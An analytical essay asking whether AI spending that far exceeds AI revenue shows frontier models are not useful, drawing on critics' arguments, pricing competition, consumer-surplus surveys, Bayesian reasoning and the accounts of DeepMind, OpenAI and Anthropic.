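# Large AI investment without matching revenue: what it does and does not say about the usefulness of frontier models

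## The argument from losses and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend far more on it than their customers pay for it. They include laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also include the hyperscalers, which build computing capacity on the largest scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent capacity to others, and Meta builds it for its own use. Observer's *The A.I. Boom Has a $2 Trillion Question* (2026) reports that Alphabet alone expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on data centres, chips and other long-term assets in 2026. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) cites an estimate by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings that these four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX have together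 spent nearly $1 trillion more than they have taken in from AI since 2024.

Some critics treat this shortfall as evidence about the technology. They reason that if people valued frontier models, the revenue would have come by now, so the models cannot be very useful and AI able to transform the economy cannot be close. Others accept the same figures but conclude only that investors have built too much or too early. This dispute began before the current boom.

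### DeepMind's losses in 2019

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had recently co-founded a robotics company, made an early and fairly careful version of the argument in a 2019 essay for Wired. He listed the losses of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought five years earlier for £400 million: $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018. *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) reports that DeepMind's 2018 accounts show revenue of £102.8 million and staff costs of £398 million. DeepMind also had £1.04 billion of debt due within the year, but £883 million of that was a loan from its parent company, and DeepMind had written assurances of support for at least another year.

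Marcus asked whether DeepMind was on the right track scientifically, whether an investment of this size made sense for Alphabet, and what the losses would mean for AI in general. He thought DeepMind had relied too heavily on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that the method had not produced self-driving cars or much progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose name for AI with the range of human abilities), and that it drew money away from approaches that borrow from cognitive science. He was much less worried about the other two questions, and did not think the losses meant that AI was falling apart. The trade site HealthExec quoted him as saying that $500 million a year "isn't a huge bet" for Alphabet, and that companies might lose enthusiasm for AI but could not risk pulling out of it.

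The losses therefore matter little to the original essay's argument. Marcus criticizes reinforcement learning for what it had failed to do, and that criticism would have been just as strong if DeepMind had broken even.

The Batch, the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, nevertheless took the essay as an indictment of recent AI and answered it in *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*. The newsletter argued that Alphabet does well to invest in young technologies, because rivals could otherwise use them against it. It said that DeepMind had mastered Go and StarCraft II and had made Google's data centres and Android phones more efficient. It added that other kinds of AI were already having a large economic effect, and that slow progress in one new technique was no reason to predict doom for all of them.

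The Batch could have made part of that reply more strongly. When Google's data centres use less electricity, Google's costs fall, but DeepMind's revenue reflects the saving only as far as Google pays DeepMind for the work. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* printed a statement in which a spokesperson credited the near-doubling of revenue in 2018 to the team that works for Google. A good part of DeepMind's revenue was therefore probably money that one arm of Alphabet paid another, so neither high nor low revenue is good evidence of how useful its work was. A single year's accounts also could not reflect the value of research that had yet to mature, such as the work on protein folding that later became DeepMind's best-known result.

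### The stronger argument

People now build a more ambitious argument on figures of this kind. Written out, it goes:

1. A useful technology earns revenue, because people and firms pay for what helps them.
2. The laboratories have had years, and ample money, to turn their models into products.
3. AI revenue remains far below AI spending.
4. So frontier models are not very useful.
5. So transformative AI is not near.

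The technology writer Ed Zitron comes close to making the first four steps of the argument. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, published in mid-2025, he calculated that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have put over $560 billion of capital expenditure into AI across 2024 and 2025 for about $35 billion of revenue. He called the boom a mirage that lacked the revenue, the returns and the "product efficacy" to matter. Marcus reasoned in the opposite direction in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), starting from a technical defect, the tendency of language models to make things up. He wrote that if nobody can fix this, generative AI probably will not earn a trillion dollars a year, and if it does not earn that, it probably will not have the impact people expect. Revenue at the time was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He allowed that it could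 grow a thousandfold but thought it reckless to assume so.

The numbered version of the argument has a gap between its first and third premises. The first connects usefulness with revenue, but the third compares revenue with spending, which depends at least as much on what investors hope models will do in five years as on what models do today. A product can earn a great deal and still earn less than investors have spent on it. The fourth step follows only if spending is a fair measure of what a useful technology would already be earning, and critics seldom defend that assumption.

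The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel avoids this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh, 2025) by comparing the laboratories' revenue with wages. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. He argues that firms would gladly spend trillions on models that could do the same work, and since revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", the models must be far less capable than the workers. This is probably the best form of the argument, because it doesn't depend on how recklessly investors behave.

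His multiple looks about ten times too large, even for its date. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes a March 2026 funding announcement in which OpenAI put its revenue at $2 billion a month. That is $24 billion a year, or roughly a thousandth of a wage bill in the tens of trillions. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year on Peck's figures, and a wage bill of, say, $30 trillion is about 460 times that. His point still holds, since spending on models remains far below spending on staff, but a ratio that changes this fast is a poor basis for a claim about the near future.

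The last step also assumes that transformative AI would arrive gradually and earn money on the way. Otherwise, weak revenue today would not count against its arriving soon. Dwarkesh does expect a gradual arrival, with models earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without yet automating all knowledge work. He also expects human-level AI within a decade or two, so "not near" in his case means a fairly short time.

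### Four conclusions that people confuse

At least four different claims get support from the same shortfall, and writers slide from one to another.

The boldest claim is that the models are useless, or nearly so. Zitron wrote of the "least-useful most-expensive cloud software" in the world. This claim is harder to infer from low revenue when revenue is rising. According to The Argument, Zitron turned to the possibility that OpenAI misstates its figures, perhaps by counting free usage as income, though he said he had no proof.

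A more common claim is that the models are useful but overpriced or overbuilt. In *The Big Problem With AI*, the economist Baker (2026) describes a friend, a lawyer, who pays Anthropic $20 a month and finds the product very useful. If a million American lawyers did the same, Anthropic would collect $240 million a year, which Baker compares with lease commitments of hundreds of billions a year. That annual figure may be too high, since Observer puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments (contracts to buy or lease computing capacity) at nearly $900 billion, spread over many years. The subscriptions would be tiny next to either number. Baker's calculation assumes that every customer pays the cheap flat rate, but he also cites data from the payments company Ramp in which 1% of firms account for 80% of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks most of those firms are AI companies funded by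 venture capital, so their spending does little to reassure him. Either way, his friend is a counterexample to the fourth step of the numbered argument, because he gets a lot of use out of a product that brings in very little money.

Marcus has drifted towards this position too. In *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, he conceded that "the tools have their uses" before saying that the economics had never made sense. Cummings, one of the Stanford economists, told Peck that he expects AI to make trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but too late to justify present investments.

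Another claim is that a particular company will fail. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, recalls that Yahoo led the early internet and BlackBerry the early smartphone, but neither won. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, whom Futurism quotes, expects OpenAI to struggle to raise the capital it needs and adds that its failure "wouldn’t be an indictment of AI". Marcus made a related point in June 2026 when he compared the companies that build data centres to airlines. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports that he expects them to face small margins, intense competition and high expenses. That prediction is compatible with AI being useful, since hardly anyone doubts that flying is useful.

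The remaining claim, that transformative AI is not near, is largely independent of the rest. Baker could be right about overbuilding even if such AI arrives in 2032, and a laboratory could make a steady profit from coding assistants without transformative AI ever arriving.

### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other writers use different thresholds, usually for what they call AGI, and how much we can infer from revenue depends on the threshold. Dwarkesh's is a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Smith finds that people use "AGI" to mean AI that beats humans at most or all reasoning tasks, AI that replaces most human jobs, or a godlike superintelligence that emerges all at once. He thinks AI will probably reach the reasoning threshold at some point, but that job replacement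 is harder to predict because it depends on so much economics.

Revenue is decent evidence about thresholds that concern jobs, because an employer who could replace a salary with a cheaper subscription has a strong reason to buy one. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model might reason better than most people and still lack the access, reliability or knowledge of a particular office that a job requires. It is hardly evidence at all about whether a superintelligence will appear overnight. Smith compares investing in the hope that one will to Pascal's wager.

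### The two main replies

Defenders of the spending mostly give one of two answers. One is that firms take years to rearrange their work around a new technology, so the revenue and productivity gains come well after the invention. The other is that companies have to pay for infrastructure such as data centres before the demand for it exists, as they did with railways and the early internet's networks.

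Dwarkesh calls the appeal to adoption lag "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, an example he borrows from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. A model with human abilities would be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the firm could copy an instance that had already proved itself. This is a good objection to the claim that human-level AI already exists and firms are merely slow to adopt it, but a weaker one to the claim that today's models are useful but patchy and firms need time to work out where they fit.

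Neither reply gives investors much reassurance. Peck notes that much of the money goes on chips that lose their value after about five years. If the benefits take fifteen years to arrive, the technology will have proved useful, but the people who paid for the first chips will still have lost their money. Observer makes the same point about the dot-com boom, which left behind valuable infrastructure and many failed companies.

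### The accounting terms, with one invented company

Claims about losses mix several different quantities. For example, a hypothetical laboratory called Tarn might buy $10 billion of chips and servers in January, which is its capital expenditure for the year. Tarn expects the equipment to last five years, so it spreads the price over that time in its accounts, recording an expense of $2 billion a year called depreciation.

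Customers pay Tarn $100 million in January, and the monthly total rises by $50 million each month to $650 million in December. Revenue for the year is $4.5 billion. Run-rate revenue, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, is twelve times the December figure, or $7.8 billion. Both figures are accurate, but the run-rate is 73% higher.

| Tarn's year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 |
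| Cost of revenue | −1.8 |
| Research, training, sales and administration | −6.2 |
| **Operating loss** | **−3.5** |
| Interest | −0.4 |
| Rise in value of notes owed to investors (no cash) | −3.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−7.0** |

Cost of revenue is the cost of serving paying customers. For Tarn that is mostly inference, the computing that runs its models. Half of the year's depreciation is counted under inference and half under training, the computing that makes the models. After cost of revenue, Tarn keeps $2.7 billion of its $4.5 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 60%, so each sale makes money. After research and the other costs of running the business, Tarn has an operating loss of $3.5 billion.

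The net loss is twice as large, mainly because of an accounting charge unrelated to customers. Tarn once borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose during the year, the notes became more valuable, and Tarn has to record that increase as a loss.

The change in Tarn's bank balance differs from all of these figures. Tarn paid the full $10 billion in January, but only $2 billion of it appears in the year's loss. Excluding the notes, which cost no cash, Tarn paid out $11.9 billion more than it took in. Cash flow and profit can also differ this way at real companies. Observer reports that Meta, still highly profitable, had a negative free cash flow (cash from the business minus capital expenditure) of $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

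Confusing run rate with annual revenue can produce a large error. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly twice that, according to Peck, who cites a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus. Its 2026 run rate of more than $65 billion is fourteen times its 2025 revenue, but the run rate is extrapolated from a short recent period, while the 2025 figure is revenue booked over a full year. Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same money twice. By Zitron's account, $10 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion in AI revenue came from OpenAI, so adding the two companies' revenues counts some customers' money once when they pay OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays Microsoft.

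The phrase "revenue gap" is also ambiguous. It can mean a shortfall against spending or against the revenue needed to repay that spending, which the venture firm Sequoia Capital tried to estimate. Zitron compares $560 billion in spending with $35 billion in revenue, a ratio of sixteen to one, which charges the whole price of the equipment against its earliest revenue. Spread over five years, the same spending would cost $112 billion a year, about four times the $28.7 billion of AI revenue he counted for 2025. Buildings last longer than chips, which would lower the annual charge, while electricity and staff would add to the total cost. On his own mid-2025 figures, spreading the cost removes most of the gap but still leaves a large one.

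## Why revenue and usefulness can differ

People pay for what helps them, as the argument from losses assumes, but how much they pay also depends on what else they could buy. A product's value to its buyer is the most that a seller could charge for it. Revenue is price times quantity, and competition usually pushes the price far below that value, towards the cost of supplying the product.

### A $50 task that sells for $3

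Suppose a task is worth $50 to the person who wants it done. One firm's model can do it for $2 of computing, and a rival offers an equally good model for $3. The firm would lose the sale if it charged more than $3, so its revenue from the task is at most $3 and the user gains at least $47. Without the rival, the firm could charge up to $50 for the same work. If the rival's result were worth only $40, buying it would leave the user $37 better off than buying nothing, and the firm could charge up to $13 while leaving the user at least as well off.

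| Rival's offer | Highest price the firm can charge | What the user keeps | Firm's margin over its $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $0 | $48 |
| Equally good, for $3 | $3 | $47 | $1 |
| Worth only $40, for $3 | $13 | $37 | $11 |

The model is equally useful in every row. The firm can charge the rival's price plus whatever extra its own model is worth, so a firm with an excellent model will earn little per task if a competitor's model is nearly as good.

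*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) derives a similar result for a proposed marketplace in which companies bid to answer a user's query. The cheapest adequate bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. The winner's average margin settles at the difference between its own cost and that of the next-cheapest adequate provider. In the experiments, margins ranged from 10% to 71% depending on the task and the quality required. So competition needn't eliminate profit, but the margin isn't based on the answer's value to the user.

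Prices have moved as this theory predicts. Sellers bill by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. They found that the price of the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Someone who still translates as many documents with a model that good gets the same benefit as in 2023, but the seller gets about a thousandth of the revenue.

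The average price customers paid per token had barely changed, though, because they kept moving to better models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, similarly finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, but show no clear trend for flagship models. Laboratories seem to keep their prices up mainly by offering better models than those that have become cheap.

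Cheaper models could still bring in more revenue if customers bought enough of them. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a provider that cuts its price by 10% sells slightly more than 10% extra, so its revenue barely changes. Some of those sales come from other providers of the same model, so a general price cut would probably reduce the industry's revenue in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another OpenRouter study, reports that 10% lower prices go with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the cheap ones are often worse, so it is weak evidence of how much more a given model would be used if its price fell. Neither estimate covers demand from products that nobody has built yet because models used to cost too much.

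All this weakens Dwarkesh's comparison of AI revenue with wages. If two laboratories sold models that could do the whole of a $100,000 job, and running one cost a couple of thousand dollars a year, a firm wouldn't have to pay most of that salary for a model, even though, as he says, it would gladly do so. If AI did all of the world's knowledge work at 3% of present wages, it would bring in $900 billion a year, compared with a present wage bill of $30 trillion. Revenue equal to a small fraction of wages therefore doesn't show that models have a similarly small fraction of workers' abilities.

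His argument still holds in another form, because if AI did the work for 3% of the wage, firms would replace staff very fast, and employment figures would show it. The amount of work AI does is better evidence here than its revenue. Prices could also stay well above cost for some time if chips were scarce and buyers had to bid against each other for them.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

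The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the people who introduce an innovation receive about 2.2% of its value. His estimate covers American business outside farming since the Second World War and is reported in *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Nordhaus used figures for the whole sector rather than tracking individual inventions. He reasoned that if innovators kept most of the savings from a better process, prices would fall by less than costs, and profits would rise whenever productivity rose. If competitors copied the process quickly, customers would get the savings instead. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share shrinks by around 20% a year as others catch up.

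The 2.2% is a ratio of present values. A gain to society of G dollars a year that lasts indefinitely has a present value of G/r, where r is the discount rate. The innovator's share starts at 0.07G a year and decays by 20% a year, so its present value is 0.07G/(r + 0.20). The ratio of the innovator's present value to society's is therefore 0.07r/(r + 0.20), or 2.2% when r is about 9%. This is lower than the initial 7% because the benefit to society continues after the innovator's advantage has gone.

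Nordhaus also applied this framework to the dot-com boom. On his assumptions, the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if their founders and investors could keep 90% of the surplus they created, about forty times the historical share. Investors could have been right that the internet would be enormously useful and still have paid far too much for the shares.

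The 2.2% is an average over half a century and many industries. It includes many small improvements that nobody could protect, whereas a drug company with a patent keeps a much larger share while the patent lasts. The estimate also depends on separating extra profit from the ordinary return on capital in aggregate figures, which is hard to do precisely.

Nordhaus estimated the share of an innovation's value that innovators keep as profit above a normal return. Revenue also has to cover costs, so multiplying AI revenue by 45 would not give the value of AI. His estimate also can't show that any particular product is valuable, since a company with low revenue may be keeping 2% of a large value or half of a small one.

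### What people would accept to give up AI

To tell those two cases apart, researchers have to measure value separately from price. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have tried this for generative AI by estimating its consumer surplus, which is what it is worth to users minus what they pay for it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their Wall Street Journal article, which put the surplus for Americans at about $97 billion in 2024. The four leading sellers had about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year.

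Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, explains that the $97 billion in consumer surplus comes from multiplying $98 a month by 82 million users and by 12 months. It adds that the total was only about 0.33% of American GDP, somewhat less than its author had expected. The percentage only gives a sense of scale, because GDP measures production rather than consumer surplus. Still, it suggests a product that many people like but that was nowhere near transforming the economy.

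*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and gives later figures. The researchers asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said yes or no. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share who refused each sum. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average amount users would accept. People who give up a paid tool also stop paying for it, so in principle their answers already leave out its price.

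In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month, based on 1,908 usable responses. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the results, puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion. The rise since March came from more people using AI, while the average value per user fell slightly.

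The average comes from a very uneven distribution. The median user in March 2026 would have accepted about $11, so the half of users who value AI least account for less than 5% of the total. If every user placed the median value on AI, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year. The average is the correct figure for calculating a total, but it depends heavily on people who turned down large sums, including the 12% who turned down $500. The calculation stops at $500, which probably understates how much those people value AI, if they meant what they said.

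The main problem is that respondents did not actually have to give up their chatbots, and people often answer differently when the money and the sacrifice are real. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Respondents came from an online panel and may be keener on AI than most users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the hypothetical answers and the online sample as limitations, but argue that any bias probably affects each survey similarly, so the changes between surveys are more reliable than the levels. They add that the loss from a year without AI might be more than twelve times the loss from a month without it, which would make the totals too low.

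Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The 2026 paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Slides by Collis list 2,000 respondents for the survey at the end of 2024, while the 2026 paper reports a December 2024 sample of 502 with a median of only 52 cents. The paper's July 2025 average, $98, is the same as the one behind the earlier $97 billion estimate, so the apparent growth between the two estimates comes entirely from a larger count of users.

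Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for 2025, a figure based on a mid-2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner. The data are probably too rough to support a ratio as exact as twelvefold, but only a very large bias could account for the whole gap.

The same survey helps explain why sellers don't collect more of this value. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one, other things being equal. The survey question was about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $124 for that might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT alone, because they could use Gemini instead, so OpenAI can charge them only for what ChatGPT offers beyond Gemini.

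### Cheap models and the trillion-dollar target

Baker's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), published that November after a sharp fall in AI share prices, centres its case against the laboratories on competition. It claims that OpenAI and Anthropic would need more than $1 trillion a year in revenue to be profitable, and that they can't get it because AI is cheap. Baker doesn't make clear whether that figure is for each company or for both combined.

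Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Baker thinks these can do the vast majority of what people and companies want from AI for about 50 cents per million tokens of output, around 1% of the price of the most expensive American models, which cost as much as $40. The American laboratories also have cheap models, but to take in $500 billion at 50 cents per million tokens, they would have to sell a billion billion tokens, which Baker converts into 75 trillion 20-page papers. In a follow-up the next day, *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* (2026), he asked whether the reader's family needs 1.6 million such papers a year.

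Baker's argument is about profit. It relies on cheap models being good enough for nearly everything, and if they are, users get almost all of the benefit of AI for very little money. Baker's complaint is that frontier models add too little to what cheap ones already do, which is not evidence against the usefulness of AI as a whole.

American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) also accepts that language models have value, but argues that without huge productivity gains, customers won't pay enough to meet the industry's revenue forecasts. That is probably true, but revenue could fall short even with huge gains if several companies sold models of similar quality.

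Marcus has made a version of the competition argument since 2023. In *China catches up*, he reasons that laboratories have no lasting advantage over each other, so more competitors enter, price wars follow and profits become scarce. He adds that the models are too unreliable to command premium prices for long. Unreliability would make the models less useful, but low prices alone are not evidence of it, because a price war would lower prices for reliable models too.

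Baker overstates his case when he writes that "almost no one has any use" for frontier models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports August 2026 figures from the software company Vercel, which runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models. Open-weight models handled 56% of tokens but received only 14% of spending, so customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models, although cheaper ones were available through the same gateway. Anthropic alone received 64% of spending. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at twice the price per token of OpenAI's previous leading model, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models within two days.

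The trend is more favourable to him. The open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway had been 13% in April. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet never reached 30% of tokens on OpenRouter. By early October 2026, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had 48% of requests on OpenRouter, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek's cheapest service cost 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

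Who seems to be winning depends heavily on whether you count requests, tokens or dollars. Both platforms serve developers, who aren't typical customers. The need for a frontier model varies a lot by task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated translation and role-play. Baker's forecast could come true if more kinds of work become like translation and rarely need a frontier model.

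His 20-page papers are a poor unit for judging demand, because developers also pay for the text a model reads and for its intermediate reasoning. A program that searches a large codebase and tests its own changes can use millions of tokens to alter a few lines. Even so, a billion billion tokens is about 10,000 times what OpenRouter handled in 2025. OpenRouter has only a small part of the market, but demand would still have to grow enormously for cheap tokens alone to pay for the data centres.

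### Revenue that overstates usefulness

High revenue can also lead people to overestimate a model's usefulness. Suppose a task costs $8 to run and is worth $5 to the user, and a laboratory uses investors' money to sell it for $3. The user gains $2 and the laboratory records $3 of revenue, but the service costs more than it is worth. The user would not buy it at a price that covered the cost. How far this happens depends on the laboratories' gross margins.

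The user in this example still gets more than they pay for. Revenue exceeds usefulness only when buyers pay more than a product is worth to them, which mostly happens when they don't yet know its worth or are spending someone else's money. A firm that budgets $1 million to test whether a model can handle its insurance claims will spend the money even if it can't. The trial may be a sensible way to find out, but the laboratory earns the same revenue from it whether or not the model works.

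Employees who choose how much AI to use seldom pay for it themselves, and some have had reasons to use too much. CounterPunch's *Does US AI Depend on Big Companies Throwing Money in the Toilet?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which companies rewarded mid-level staff for using AI. Amazon had a leaderboard of its workers' usage. CounterPunch suggests that such unproductive spending was a big factor in AI revenue growth, but gives no estimate of the amount. It also reports that companies have begun to question the bills. Renewals by firms that have seen what AI costs them are therefore much better evidence of usefulness than purchases from a first year's budget.

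### How far a revenue gap should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the belief's starting probability, how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely it would be if the belief were false. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that transformative AI is near, then learn that AI revenue is far below AI spending.

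A forecaster might start with a 20% probability that transformative AI is near. If it is near, they might expect a large gap between AI investment and revenue with probability 0.8, because investors who saw it coming would build ahead of demand. If it isn't near, they might expect the gap with probability 0.9, because investors could wrongly believe that it was, and revenue would probably be lower. After seeing the gap, their probability that transformative AI is near would be (0.20 × 0.8) / (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.88, or about 18%, which is only slightly below the original 20%.

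By contrast, near-zero revenue after several years on the market would lower the 20% to about 2% if its probability were 0.05 with transformative AI near and 0.5 otherwise. These numbers are illustrative, and the table adds two more cases to show how much the result depends on them.

| Evidence | Probability if transformative AI is near | Probability if it is not | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
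| Revenue far below spending | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Revenue near zero | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Revenue near zero, for someone who expects a sudden arrival | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Revenue tripling in a year | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |

How much the estimate changes in each row depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A revenue gap would halve the 20% only if it were less than half as likely with transformative AI near as without it. Such a ratio seems hard to defend, because spending depends so heavily on investors' hopes.

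Suppose the same customers pay $100 billion a year for the same models in two investment climates. The gap between investment and revenue is $100 billion if cautious investors spend $200 billion, and $600 billion if excited investors spend $700 billion. The second gap is six times the first, although the models are equally useful.

The level and growth of revenue depend much more on customers than the gap between investment and revenue does. They are still imperfect evidence of usefulness, and high revenue is stronger evidence than low revenue. Leaving aside trials and waste, customers who pay $100 billion must be getting at least $100 billion of value, whereas low revenue could mean either low value or strong competition. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. If he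 is even roughly right, the near-zero rows of the table don't apply.

Spending is also growing, but it is less clear how fast. American firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they had spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, about 50% more. The Atlanta Fed scales the 2026 figure up to roughly $280 billion for American private firms alone. That is more than twice Azhar's figure for nearly the whole world, so the firms were probably counting much more than payments for generative AI. Baker writes that the laboratories' revenue growth has slowed sharply since the second quarter of 2026. If the slowdown lasts, it will be better evidence for the sceptics than the revenue gap is.

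## What the laboratories' accounts show

Baker is right about a slowdown at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's filings. OpenAI's quarterly growth rose from 18% to about 50% over the same period, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. Their combined revenue still grew by nearly half, from about $18 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third.

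### Audited, filed and leaked figures

These figures are not equally reliable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus that American law requires before a public share sale. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later with results to the end of September. The full-year accounts in such a filing must be audited, but the results for later quarters usually aren't.

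OpenAI has not published its accounts. Its 2025 figures come from an audited statement that became public through Zitron's reporting, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the Financial Times verified it. The 2026 figures come from investor presentations that reporters have seen or heard about.

| Laboratory and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
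| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $60.4 billion | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | not public | Investor documents, leaked |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $80.7 billion | Filed, interim |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $23.3 billion | Filed, interim |

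Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion, up 1,089% from the year before, which implies revenue of about $386 million in 2024. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

### DeepMind's internal price

DeepMind's accounts are audited and public, but they are the least informative of the three about usefulness. After the losses that Marcus listed in 2019, the company reported a profit of about £44 million for 2020, compared with a loss of about £477 million the year before. Its revenue roughly tripled to about £826 million.

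DeepMind's research did not necessarily become three times as useful in a year. Its revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, so its profit depends partly on a price that Alphabet sets as both buyer and seller. If DeepMind spent £700 million on work for Google, it would lose £400 million by charging £300 million and make £50 million by charging £750 million, but Alphabet's total profit would be the same either way. Tax rules limit how far a group can adjust such prices, but research like DeepMind's has no market price to check them against.

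DeepMind now develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, which outside customers pay Google to use. Neither DeepMind's early losses nor its later profits are a sound basis for judging its science.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI sells to the public, so its revenue is much better evidence of its models' usefulness. Its costs in 2025 came to $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier. The net loss of $60.4 billion is nearly three times the operating loss, so it greatly overstates the cost of running OpenAI.

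Microsoft's filings reflect these losses because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has to count a share of its results. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* relays a calculation by The Register from Microsoft's report for the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft deducted $3.1 billion from its profit, which implies that OpenAI lost about $11.5 billion in three months. That is more than half of OpenAI's operating loss for the whole year, so the estimate probably includes items other than running costs.

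The 2026 figures show large losses on much higher revenue. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) reports that OpenAI told investors its adjusted operating margin had improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. Its loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because costs rose by about $4 billion while revenue rose by a little over $3 billion.

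"Adjusted" means that a company has left out some expenses, often including the shares it pays its staff, so OpenAI's full operating loss is probably larger. Reports often compare OpenAI's adjusted loss with Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which is unadjusted. Anthropic's adjusted margin for the quarter was 15%, according to Sacra's account of the filing. On its own adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, though the two companies may adjust for different things.

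Part of OpenAI's loss also comes from serving people who don't pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The other billion or so cost money to serve and bring in little revenue besides advertising. The value they get from ChatGPT would add to the consumer surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure. A large loss can therefore come from many people finding a free product useful, although that doesn't show they would pay for it.

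### Why OpenAI had two run rates

In late September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was approaching $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that on 8 October a person familiar with the matter put the September figure at almost $50 billion. The difference came mostly from an attempt to put OpenAI's revenue on the same basis as Anthropic's, not from a loss of sales.

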